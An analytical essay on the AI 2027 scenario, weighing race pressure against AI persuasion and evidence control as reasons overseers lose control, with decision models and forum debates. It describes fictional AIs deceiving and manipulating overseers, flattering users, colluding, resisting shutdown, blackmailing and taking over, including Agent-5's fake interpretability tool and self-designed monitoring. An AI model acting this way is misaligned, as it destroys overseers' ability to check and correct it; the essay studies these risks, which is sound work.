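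She called the process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers would find unexpected damage after a flight, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it and decide that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. The warnings were mixed, because some flights came back damaged and later ones did not. Some warnings seemed unlikely to recur, and those that did recur became routine.

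OpenBrain's patching in April and its burden of proof both look much like this. A chief engineer on the booster project told Vaughan that, to justify the cost and delay of a redesign, you had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". On the eve of the Challenger launch, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, as Vaughan notes in *System Effects*, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Similarly, OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down over proven lies but not over suspicious probe readings.

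Oversight is also weak in both cases. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and outside inspectors heard only about problems that the agency's engineers already considered serious. OpenBrain had promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British know nothing about the models it uses internally.

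The comparison with the shuttle's O-rings fails partly because a scheming AI, unlike an O-ring, has every reason to behave well until it is safe not to. Each safe flight gave NASA some real information about the seals, even if engineers read too much into it. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for Agent-4 than it was for the shuttle.

NASA's managers and engineers agreed about the risk for years, until the night before the Challenger launch. They had reviewed each problem through an official procedure and reached the wrong answer. OpenBrain's failure is different because its safety team objects in writing, loses, and keeps objecting, and the company ignores the urgent memos.

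Some of what OpenBrain does is deliberate. Its managers fire people who might talk, and its chief executive feigns neutrality. This conduct fits rather well with the picture of calculating managers that Vaughan rejected for NASA. Even for NASA, Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, objected to her account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The same objection would apply to any account of OpenBrain that left its leaders no choice, since they choose differently in the slowdown ending.

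### Profit and national rivalry

NASA had no profits to protect, but it competed for federal money and for supremacy in space. According to Vaughan, this competition put it under pressure to cut costs and launch on time. Removing the profit motive from OpenBrain, for example by nationalising it, would therefore not guarantee that its managers listened to warnings.

*Commercial incentives* are the revenue, investment and market position that a company expects to lose by slowing down, and OpenBrain has a lot of each. It is worth $1 trillion, and in 2026 it takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's revenue and costs will both roughly triple each year, which would bring OpenBrain's revenue to roughly $100 billion in 2027. Because OpenBrain spends more than it earns, it depends on investors, who fund it because it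 is the leader.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against its American competitors. The race with American competitors mostly determines what it sells. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous model, Agent-1-mini when they seem to be catching up again, and Agent-3-mini when their models are nearly as capable as its automated programmer. It keeps its best systems for its own research. It cites Agent-2's dangers when it withholds the model, but its real reason is to concentrate on using AI to speed up AI development.

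The decision on Agent-4 is about that internal research, so no sales depend on it directly. American competitors are also further behind than DeepCent. In July they are approaching what OpenBrain had six months earlier, while in October DeepCent is two months behind. A pause of several weeks would therefore threaten the lead over China well before it threatened OpenBrain's position at home. This helps explain why only DeepCent appears in the case for continuing, although an executive addressing government officials was unlikely to mention the share price anyway.

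Fear of China is also convenient for the company. In July its competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. In October, an executive who sincerely worries about Chinese AI would recommend the same policy as one who worries about investors, so readers can't tell which motive is at work. The motives are easier to distinguish in November, when OpenBrain's leaders argue against the pause treaty. Fear of losing to China explains their opposition poorly. Money explains it better, but so does the wish to keep their power, which the White House had just threatened by considering replacing the chief executive.

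The slowdown ending is the best evidence of how much commerce matters by itself. In it, the President shuts down the AI projects of the five leading American competitors, sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain and brings their leaders into its management. This leaves OpenBrain without a serious commercial rival at home, yet three months later the President and his advisers still choose to race China.

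## What Agent-5 does to its overseers

*AI 2027* offers little support for the persuasion reading before November 2027, because the committee votes to keep Agent-4 before any AI tries to win its members over. Once OpenBrain starts using Agent-5, the people in charge give it nearly everything it asks for. By then they have spent months getting used to AI advice, most of it from Agent-3, which had no plan to take power.

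### Agent-3 and the habit of taking advice

Agent-3 is honest where researchers can check its answers, mainly on well-defined machine learning tasks. On more philosophical questions, it tells people what they want to hear. If someone asks about politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites. If it knows that the person disagrees with that view, it agrees with the person instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that training has implicitly taught Agent-3 to agree with OpenBrain's internal narrative about the AI race, which stresses optimism and condemns "doomerism". Employees who ask whether current methods are safe therefore hear the company's own view from a system that knows more about machine learning than most of them do, and they find the answer "measured and sober".

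Because of Agent-3's flattery, OpenBrain misses a warning sign. A franker Agent-3 could have shown the company how the model's training had gone wrong, but this one repeats the official line.

From June, Agent-3 also advises OpenBrain on how to divide its resources and handle the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but less so as Agent-3 builds a strong record on short-term decisions. This is the start of *deference*, which means following an AI's advice because its past advice was good, without checking the reasons. Researchers also learn to stop arguing, because day after day they propose an idea and the AIs immediately send back a report explaining that they tested it in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

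The record that earns this trust covers decisions whose results arrive quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Agent-3's flattery makes it less useful where the effects of a decision are hard to judge. Whether to trust the next AI is one of those decisions, so an AI's good advice on budgets is poor evidence that its advice on Agent-4 is good.

Agent-3's influence is hard to find in the October vote, though. Agent-3 reports the odd results in Agent-4's alignment work, so leaders who simply deferred to it would have taken the warning more seriously. No one at the committee's briefing voices concern about being manipulated, even though the *New York Times* story about the leaked memo mentions tests of Agent-4's persuasion abilities. The habit of deference matters more in November, when the AI giving advice has something to hide.

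### The evidence the committee sees

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company "after some debate on alignment and control issues". Agent-5 was not yet in use, so it could hardly have swayed that debate. Once deployed, it reads the company's emails and Slack messages to work out what would make the Oversight Committee stop the project and what would make the committee trust it more. It then makes sure that no evidence that would lead the committee to stop the project ever appears, and it produces plenty of evidence that builds the committee's trust.

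The best example is in a footnote, where Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. People can test such a tool only on cases where they already know the answer, so they cannot check what it reports about Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

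Members with no stake in the answer would also have been fooled, unless they refused to rely on instruments Agent-5 had made. By November, OpenBrain has largely given up that protection, partly to save money. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and it is hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI. Most of the monitoring therefore falls to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system, and humans can read all of its code but can't understand it.

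Agent-5 then shows the committee what it could do with more freedom. It could run power plants and data centres more efficiently, develop profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain, help with defence research and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas, but keeps the monitoring in place. Its members presumably still think they are being careful.

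Kokotajlo and colleagues write that persuading the committee "isn't a particularly difficult" task, because it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was only a few months behind. They date the earlier decision to "months ago", but the vote took place in October and this scene is set in November, so the period without incident is much shorter than their wording suggests.

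Agent-5 helps create the clean record by hiding proof that Agent-4 has been lying about its research the whole time. It has nothing to do with the committee's earlier decision or with China's position. In the slowdown ending, proof of Agent-4's lies is enough to make OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down. In November, Agent-5 therefore keeps people who would act on proof from getting any, which the humans' own motives could not do alone.

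### Advice, favours and affection

In December, the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee anyone has ever had, but 100 times faster. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day.

Officials come to rely on Agent-5 mainly because it explains complicated issues better than any human and finds better ways for them to get what they want. By the middle of 2028 the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". The few who refuse to use it are called luddites or dinosaurs, though never by Agent-5, which is always gracious, and they lose out to rivals who do use it. So even an official who sees through Agent-5 has a career reason to keep using it, just as fear of losing to China gives the United States a reason to keep racing.

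Agent-5 abuses this reliance by giving advice that plays down arguments for anything that would hurt its interests. It also trades favours. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' example, it tells one official that a certain senator is interested in an issue and might support "our agenda" if they worked with her. Human politicians do this too. As Democratic leader in the Senate in the 1950s, Lyndon Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged swaps of committee seats, votes and campaign money. He became powerful even though many of his colleagues disliked him. Agent-5 has another advantage, because it hears all sides in private. The copies that handle classified material have hidden ways of passing useful secrets to the rest.

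Senior officials also grow attached to Agent-5, and losing it would feel like both working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Later, even people who distrust it "often mellow out after long conversations" because it is so lovable and wise. This is the closest the story comes to superpersuasion, since these people start out opposed and change their minds.

AI 2027 mentions blackmail in only half a sentence. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, and it does something nefarious, such as "maybe blackmailing an especially recalcitrant official", only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

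The text never ties the favours, the affection or the blackmail to a particular decision, such as passing a bill because of the senator's deal or keeping Agent-5 running because an official would miss it. This weakens the persuasion reading, but its defenders can fairly reply that it is hard for a story to show why people did not make a decision. In December people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, and it rejects an open coup because the humans might "pull the plug", but nobody proposes doing so. Officials who depend on an adviser and enjoy its company are unlikely to look for reasons to get rid of it.

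The dates weaken this answer somewhat. Kokotajlo and colleagues say December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. But Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials only "within a few months", and its critics don't mellow until 2028. If humans do lose their last chance in December, they lose it before most of the friendships have formed. The committee had given Agent-5 its new powers in November, on the basis of false evidence and impressive prototypes.

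Prosperity also helps win people over, and much of what persuades them in 2028 is real. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and people remember that earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes came to nothing. Agent-5 manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy for it to replace them. Before OpenBrain releases it to the public, Agent-5 also gets a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. A footnote confirms that this particular claim is true.

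### The warning about Chinese weapons

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons that could withstand all of this. The generals set aside their discomfort about removing humans from the decisions that lead to using a weapon, and speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the defence industry.

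This scene supports the persuasion reading more clearly than any other in the story. A named audience hears a specific claim and overcomes a reservation, and a decision follows directly.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether the claim was true when Agent-5 made it, but it soon becomes true. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and by 2029 both countries are full of new weapons. Each AI's warning leads its own country to build the weapons that the other AI warns about. An American general who doubted Agent-5 in early 2028 would have seen its claim confirmed by satellite photographs a year later. By then DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, and the two have agreed to support each other's interests against the humans.

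The generals were easy to frighten. American officials had feared a disabling Chinese lead since the previous August, and military planners can overestimate an enemy without AI's help, as they did in the late 1950s when they believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The scene also comes after the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, so it explains how the AIs get their weapons and factories better than how they escaped supervision.

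### Could a typical lobbyist have done it?

Kokotajlo and colleagues depict Agent-5's influence over people as ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done very well. Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than any other lobbyist, and it defends a story about its own trustworthiness that many important people already believe. Those people also have plenty of other things to worry about, including the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. In a note called "Superpersuasion", Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are deliberately not claiming that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. They answer "Well, maybe!" to whether it could type some text that made a person betray their country, but they are not sure this would work on a typical individual, so they leave it out.

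AI 2027 also says that its plot would still hold together if Agent-5 had no more charm, strategic sense or political skill than a typical corporate lobbyist. If anything, it says, the scenario underestimates superhuman persuasion, because the plot makes no real use of it. Taken at face value, this note rules out the strong version of the persuasion reading. But writers can be wrong about what their own plot needs, so we should check which of Agent-5's actions a lobbyist could manage.

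| What Agent-5 does | What follows | Could a typical lobbyist do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides and fabricates evidence about its goals | The committee grants it more autonomy | No |
| Gives excellent advice on every subject | Officials stop questioning its recommendations | No |
| Trades favours | Politicians support its agenda | Yes, with less inside knowledge |
| Charms people on video calls | Officials use it for hours a day, and critics soften | No |
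| Perhaps blackmails an official | A stubborn official gives way | Yes |
| Warns of Chinese weapons and offers better ones | The military takes humans out of the loop | The warning yes, the weapons no |

The fake interpretability tool is the hardest item to do without. Building it takes a deep understanding of how neural networks work and how researchers would test the tool, which no lobbyist has. Strictly speaking, the note's claim still holds, because the note lowers only Agent-5's social and strategic skills. An Agent-5 with a lobbyist's charm would still be the best AI researcher in the world. It would also know roughly which evidence to hide, since it is easy to guess that a committee would react badly to proof of lying. Its advice and weapons would be just as good, because their quality depends on knowledge and speed.

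Charm is the only social ability the text shows Agent-5 using that a lobbyist could not match, and the plot would work without it. An Agent-5 with an average personality would still be more useful than anyone else working in Washington. Fewer of its critics would soften in 2028, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that those who stay suspicious can only repeat arguments that sound like conspiracy theories.

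The note claims too much about strategy. One of Agent-5's proposals to the military is to put it in charge of command and control, on the grounds that it proves in every wargame to be "by far the best strategist the US has". With a lobbyist's grasp of strategy, it would lose those games and much of the case for giving it command. It also has to hide its real aims for more than two years, across hundreds of thousands of copies and daily conversations with powerful people, while negotiating with a rival superintelligence, and a typical lobbyist would eventually slip up.

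So the plot seems to need superhuman technical deception, superhuman usefulness and very good planning, but only ordinary charm. Training officials to resist flattery would not protect them from instruments that give false readings. They would need a way to check the AI that the AI did not help build.

In a footnote to the same note, Kokotajlo and colleagues point to the AI box experiment, a role-playing game associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One person plays an AI locked in a computer, another plays its guard, and the AI wins if it persuades the guard to let it out. They find it amazing that any guard loses, since guards need only refuse. Some guards have lost and others have won. The game is a fair answer to people who are certain that nothing an AI said could persuade them, but it is poor evidence about how officials would act, because a guard who gives in loses only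 the game.

Alexander gives persuasion somewhat more weight. In his takeaways on Astral Codex Ten, he treats it as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster and from fewer social encounters than others, and he sees no reason why an AI could not learn it quickly too. He writes that someone who expects superintelligences to be able to invent nanobots and starships "yet unable to navigate social situations" has watched too much 1960s science fiction. In his view, even an AI that only matched the best humans could combine the talents of Bill Clinton, Otto von Bismarck and Taylor Swift. He also warns readers who think they are immune to charm that there will be a version for them, perhaps one that resembles their favourite clear-thinking writer.

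However, Alexander begins with China when he explains why governments would support a superintelligence's plans for the economy. If full automation makes an economy grow by 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation by 25 percent, he argues, then waiting more than a year or so is "slow-motion national suicide". If two economies started out equal, the faster one would be twice the size of the slower one in under four years at those rates. He then adds that persuasion is a trainable skill, and that AIs better than humans at every trainable skill will generally get what they want. Competition with China would probably be enough to secure governments' support even without persuasion.

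### Persuasion or deference?

If charm does so little, persuasion may be the wrong word for what happens to Agent-5's overseers. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued about this in early 2026 after one of them posted *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. The writer had run several *AI 2027* tabletop exercises and thought that most players pictured a salesman and so underestimated how persuasive the AIs would be. The writer had in mind an adviser whom people nearly always benefit from believing, which makes it hard to notice when one particular claim is false.

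The post illustrates this with a busy politician whose AI wants to get rid of a longtime human adviser. The AI says the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff happens to mention that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. The AI fabricates a think tank report purporting to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, and the politician's inbox fills with emails, some real and some synthetic, about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. By now the lie has half a dozen apparent sources, which all lead back to the same AI.

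The writer considers what shapes people's beliefs, such as a source's track record, the opinions of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and evidence, and concludes that nearly all of these would favour a powerful AI. The hardest to exploit is a determined effort to find the truth, which the writer expects from few officials. The writer thinks such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", like firing a loyal adviser, but could not make them believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The argument also assumes close to the worst case, in which the AI is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, training has failed to stop it and different AIs may collude.

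One commenter replied sceptically, expecting AIs to be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who are often misaligned too. Advisers exaggerate the threats in their own field, for example, and have political biases. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, and democracies have survived. The commenter thought AI would be worse only if it were superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making, or if events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to it on almost everything. The commenter also suspected that developers would not let their AIs say whatever they liked on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

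The post's writer answered that human advisers have been fairly harmless because each can influence only a few decision-makers, and those decision-makers still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise all of them at once, summarise their documents and conversations, and take over much of their thinking. The writer also conceded that the AI might not need to be very good at persuasion, since most of the effect would come from trust and from control over information. The commenter replied that in that case the danger was a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", and that it was odd to call this persuasion.

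By then the commenter and the writer agreed about most of the mechanism. The commenter had mostly been imagining systems between Agent-3 and Agent-4, while the writer had been imagining systems between Agent-4 and Agent-5, and the commenter accepted that the temptation to defer to the stronger ones would probably be large. The commenter has the better case on the choice of word. A politician who believes an AI because it has been right about everything else is deferring to it, and would do so even if its writing were dull.

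Deference also explains only part of the example. The fabricated report and the synthetic emails are evidence control, and they would mislead even someone who had never taken the AI's advice. Deference and evidence control also reinforce each other, because people who defer stop checking, which makes evidence easier to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right 99 times out of 100 and that checking each piece of advice takes an hour. An official who checks everything will need about 100 hours to find each mistake, and most would give up long before that. A scheming AI can give accurate advice 99 times and lie only about the decision that matters to it.

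The forum argument matters in practice because the remedies differ. The post recommends countering deference and evidence control by setting AIs with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies, avoiding large memory banks that copies of one AI could share across the government, and having outside researchers publicise any model that lies. OpenBrain does roughly the opposite. Its 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank, and the one monitor that might keep up with them, Agent-4, is colluding with them. The post's writer is not confident that the remedies would work. An official who sees two trusted AIs accuse each other of lying might blame an ordinary mistake or start trusting only one of them, and an official who came to distrust both would probably lose out to less suspicious colleagues.

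### Whether slightly better than human would be enough

Others on the forum think an AI could take power by persuasion even without a long record of good advice. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a debate between its writer and a friend who believed that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, anyone who tries to grab too much power meets resistance, because societies notice strange events and adapt to them, unlike a computer that is fine one minute and hacked the next. The writer replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had taken over countries, and that an AI could do the same by choosing several ambitious people, helping all of them and backing whichever ones made progress.

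The friend's side could reply that dictators were lucky to live in unstable times. The writer accepts that luck mattered but notes that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening, and that an AI could wait too. To show that people are easy to recruit, the writer cites "AI psychosis", in which some chatbot users have wrecked their lives under the influence of an AI persona. These users are probably more vulnerable than most people, as the writer admits, so their cases are weak evidence that an AI could recruit a Cabinet secretary.

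The writer expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets and unusually easy ones, because the job attracts people who expect AI to turn out well and because everyone is biased towards things they helped to create. An AI that won over one such person would gain access to hundreds of millions of users and much of the world's software. This part of the argument is the closest to *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's leaders fit the description. In October they readily believe that quick fixes have made Agent-4 safe, and in November they give Agent-5 its first new powers. But the writer attributes such leaders' weakness to optimism and pride in their own work, which would incline them to believe good news from anyone, so the argument supports motivated reasoning as an explanation at least as much as superpersuasion.

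*AI 2027* also suggests that competition can undermine society's resistance to AI. In October, society pushes back with subpoenas, protests and summits. After that, competition favours Agent-5, because politicians and companies that use it beat those that do not. Each of them gains by using it, and none can stop its rise by abstaining, so choices that benefit each user can still give power to an AI.

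Some readers of the post doubted that superhuman persuasion would come early. One argued that persuasion has affected human reproduction for a very long time, so evolution has probably optimised our minds for it far more than for mathematics or programming, and AI should overtake us in it much later. This is a good challenge to Alexander's view that the most charming human is unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible, but it shows only that humans have had a lot of practice. Evolution also worked on running speed without getting anywhere near the physical limit. The same reader was unsure, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on a forum where people ask others to change their minds. Another replied that such a forum attracts people who like careful reasoning, and that persuading them takes a different skill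 from raw persuasion. Experiments that measure how far AIs can change people's opinions are more direct evidence than either comment.

Readers also disagreed about what skill at persuasion consists of. One thought it mostly means working out what people want and showing them how to get it, which an AI could optimise by simulating its listeners and trying out arguments on them. Another objected that cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs, power games and social pressure, and changed what their followers wanted. Agent-5 mostly fits the first description, because it gives officials prosperity, good advice and a lead over China, all of which they already wanted.

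Someone then asked what a superpersuasive AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. The answer was that it would convince everyone the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. The same person added that, apart from the takeover, this is probably what would happen if the problem really had been solved. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* supports this. In it, researchers have to judge Safer-4, a superintelligence that turns out to be obedient. They rely on a safety case and tests that AIs mostly wrote, and they disagree about whether to believe them. They have more reason to trust Safer-4 than the committee had to trust Agent-5, because they started from Safer-1, whose reasoning they could read, and worked up from there.

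## Removing one cause at a time

By November 2027, fear of China and the AIs' influence push OpenBrain's overseers in the same direction. Closer reading can't separate their effects, because most scenes contain both. A small calculation makes it clearer what would have to be true for either one to decide the outcome.

### A simple decision model

Suppose the people in charge believe there is a chance *p* that their AI is misaligned. *D* is the loss if a misaligned AI stays in use, and *R* is the expected loss from pausing, such as falling behind China or losing customers to a competitor. The expected loss from keeping the AI in use is *p* times *D*, so they continue when that is less than *R*. This section uses invented numbers, with *D* set at 100, only to show how the causes interact.

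| Situation | *p* | *R* | *p* × *D* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 30% | 10 | 30 | Pause |
| Race pressure raises *R* | 30% | 40 | 30 | Continue |
| Persuasion lowers *p* | 5% | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| Both | 5% | 40 | 5 | Continue |

When both causes are present, the decision is overdetermined. Without the race, *R* falls to 10, which is still more than 5. Without persuasion, *p* returns to 30 percent, which is still less than 40. Someone who removed one cause at a time would see no change in the decision and might wrongly conclude that neither cause mattered.

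Weaker causes can also combine. If *R* is 20 and *p* is 30 percent, the officials pause. If motivated reasoning then halves *p* to 15 percent, they continue. With *R* at 10, they would still have paused, so both causes are necessary here. Race pressure may cause both, since people who dread a pause have more reason to want the AI to be safe.

An AI can also leave *p* unchanged and exaggerate *R*. Officials who put the chance of misalignment at 30 percent and the cost of pausing at 20 would pause. If the AI persuades them that the cost is 40, they will keep using it even though they still think it may well be misaligned. The minutes of their meeting would show only discussion of China, so officials who give the race as their reason may still have been persuaded by an AI.

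The model allows only continuing or pausing, but the majority in the slowdown ending chooses to investigate first. Suppose a few weeks of tests bring a loss of 3 and always reveal the truth. With *p* at 30 percent and *R* at 40, the expected loss is 30 from continuing and 40 from pausing. Testing first brings the loss of 3, plus a 30 percent chance of losing another 40 by having to pause, for an expected loss of 15. So even strong race pressure is a poor reason to refuse a quick and reliable test, though it is a better reason to refuse the long search for a new design that OpenBrain's safety team wants.

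Testing loses its value if the AI can fake the results. A test that always comes back clean adds 3 to the expected loss of 30, so it is worse than not testing. Persuasion also weakens the case for testing. At a *p* of 5 percent, testing and continuing both have an expected loss of 5, so a committee reassured by an AI would see little reason to test.

### A race without persuasion

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety when nobody deceives anybody. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

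A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. The team values winning over losing at *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

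With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If the two rivals were half as hostile, they would both choose complete safety. The chance of disaster also falls as *μ* grows, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps a team less.

Disaster becomes more likely when every team knows every other team's skill. The most skilled team then always wins, but it takes only the precautions that its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For the two bitter rivals, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

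AI 2027 is closest to this version, since each side knows roughly how far apart they are. According to the formula, a leader should become more careful as its lead grows. Yet in November OpenBrain's leaders use their growing lead as an argument against pausing. Either they want victory more than they fear defeat, or they no longer believe that Agent-4 and Agent-5 are dangerous. The incentive Armstrong and colleagues describe can explain the October vote but not what happens afterward.

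Their model shows that a race can be enough by itself to cause disaster, even if everyone is rational and well informed, which supports the race reading. But it leaves out everything the persuasion reading depends on. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so nobody can be too optimistic about *p*. No warning signs arrive, and the AI has no influence over the people building it. The model therefore can't show how much persuasion would add.

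### Six decisions in AI 2027

To apply the test to the race ending, we remove AI influence by supposing that the AIs do their work but don't argue for their own interests or tamper with evidence. We remove the race, as before, by putting DeepCent two years behind. The answers are judgments about a story, and some are close calls.

| Decision | Would it survive without AI influence? | Would it survive without the race? |
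|---|---|---|
| Keep Agent-4 (October 2027) | Yes without persuasion, probably not without concealment | Probably not |
| Give Agent-5 autonomy (November 2027) | Probably not | Possibly, for profit and convenience |
| Refuse the pause treaty (November 2027) | Probably | Yes |
| Take humans out of the military loop (2028) | Not so soon | Probably not |
| Replace both AIs with a joint successor (2029) | No | It would not arise |
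| Let the robot economy expand into human areas (2030) | Probably not | Yes |

No AI lobbies the committee voting on Agent-4, but Agent-4 does hide its lies. If those lies had been exposed, the committee would probably have stopped it, as OpenBrain's leaders do in the slowdown ending once they have proof. Without the race, opponents of a pause would have lost their best argument, and changing only two votes would have changed the outcome. The decision therefore depends on both race pressure and evidence control, but not on superpersuasion.

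The decision to give Agent-5 autonomy depends much more on the AI, which is hiding the proof that would have stopped the project. The race matters less here than the committee's excitement about beating China suggests, because Agent-5 also offers cheaper power and very profitable products, which a company would want even without a foreign rival.

A more distant rival would make it easier for America to pause alone but give it less reason to sign the treaty it refused. If DeepCent were two years behind, China would be even keener on a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders could say with more confidence that they were winning. America would probably also refuse without AI influence, because its leaders in the slowdown ending know that Agent-4 schemed against them and still reach no deal with China in December. The comparison isn't perfect, since they have a safer AI by then.

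The generals' decision in 2028 requires both race pressure and AI persuasion. Agent-5 warns the generals and promises them new weapons, and the rivalry makes the warning believable. In the model's terms, Agent-5 is raising *R*.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, both countries have built the weapons by 2029, and the rest of the world is horrified. After a long debate, with AIs assisting, the two governments agree to stop the buildup. The superintelligences themselves propose the central term of the deal, that a new AI called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two countries' AIs design it together, and international monitors watch as America replaces Agent-5 on all its chips. China does the same with its own AI.

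The deal is a sham, because to avoid fighting each other, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have built a successor that serves them both. The monitors can confirm that the chips run Consensus-1, but not what its goals are. Two frightened governments might well have made some kind of peace without AI advice, but they would hardly have come up with this one. Race pressure can't explain the deal, because the deal ends the race, but the race does create the danger of war, which makes almost any peace look good.

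The same two countries failed to agree on a pause in 2027. The pause would have held the AIs back, whereas the 2029 deal gives one AI the power that two had shared. This is good evidence that the AIs' advice affects which agreements the humans reach, though by 2029 the world is also full of new weapons, which gives the humans a stronger reason to sign.

The last decision is to let the robot economy expand into areas where people live. By early 2030 it has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 asks for more room. AI 2027 says this would have met resistance earlier because of the pollution, but now trillions of dollars are at stake, the AI has captured government and media, and it has "little trouble getting permission". Early investors in the zones have already become trillionaires, so commercial incentives alone might have won approval in some places, but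 probably not everywhere. The race is irrelevant because Consensus-1 has no rival.

### Does persuasion matter more as the story goes on?

AI influence grows as the story goes on. It affects the October vote only through what Agent-4 conceals, but it is central to the November decision to grant autonomy, and by 2030 it extends across the whole political system. The race matters most in October 2027 and again in 2028, and is over by the end of 2029.

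But the humans' choices matter less and less over the same period, so AI influence is strongest when it has the least effect on the outcome. In late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them. If governments refused to let the robots expand, Consensus-1 could use force, so their permission mainly saves it trouble.

AI persuasion probably makes the most difference in November 2027, when people can still stop the project and Agent-5 keeps them from learning why they should. It does this mostly by controlling the evidence they see. The scenes that most resemble superpersuasion come too late to matter much. The AIs use a great deal of persuasion over the whole story, but it plays a much smaller part in the decisions that led humans to lose control.

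Trust also grows without any argument. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it attacks, and people's estimate of *p* falls with every quiet week, although a patient AI that meant to betray them would be just as quiet.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin thinks people could resist even a very persuasive AI. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts the scenario's assumptions about progress for the sake of argument, but objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everybody else's defences roughly where they were. He makes this objection about biological weapons and hacking as well as persuasion.

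Buterin proposes countering persuasion with a less centralised flow of information and with "defensive AI" that runs on a person's own device and acts in that person's interests. He cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone as an early example. A superintelligent persuader would then face a human whose AI adviser is only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Buterin concedes that getting such tools to everyone would take too long. But because everything important in AI 2027 happens within about one election cycle, it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions, and he says many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

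Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He said academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could be hindering them with regulation and distractions. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps pace with attack, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. Lifland thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to evaluate alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned AI. He added that Agent-5 would have to stop them from learning how, which might be hard for an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

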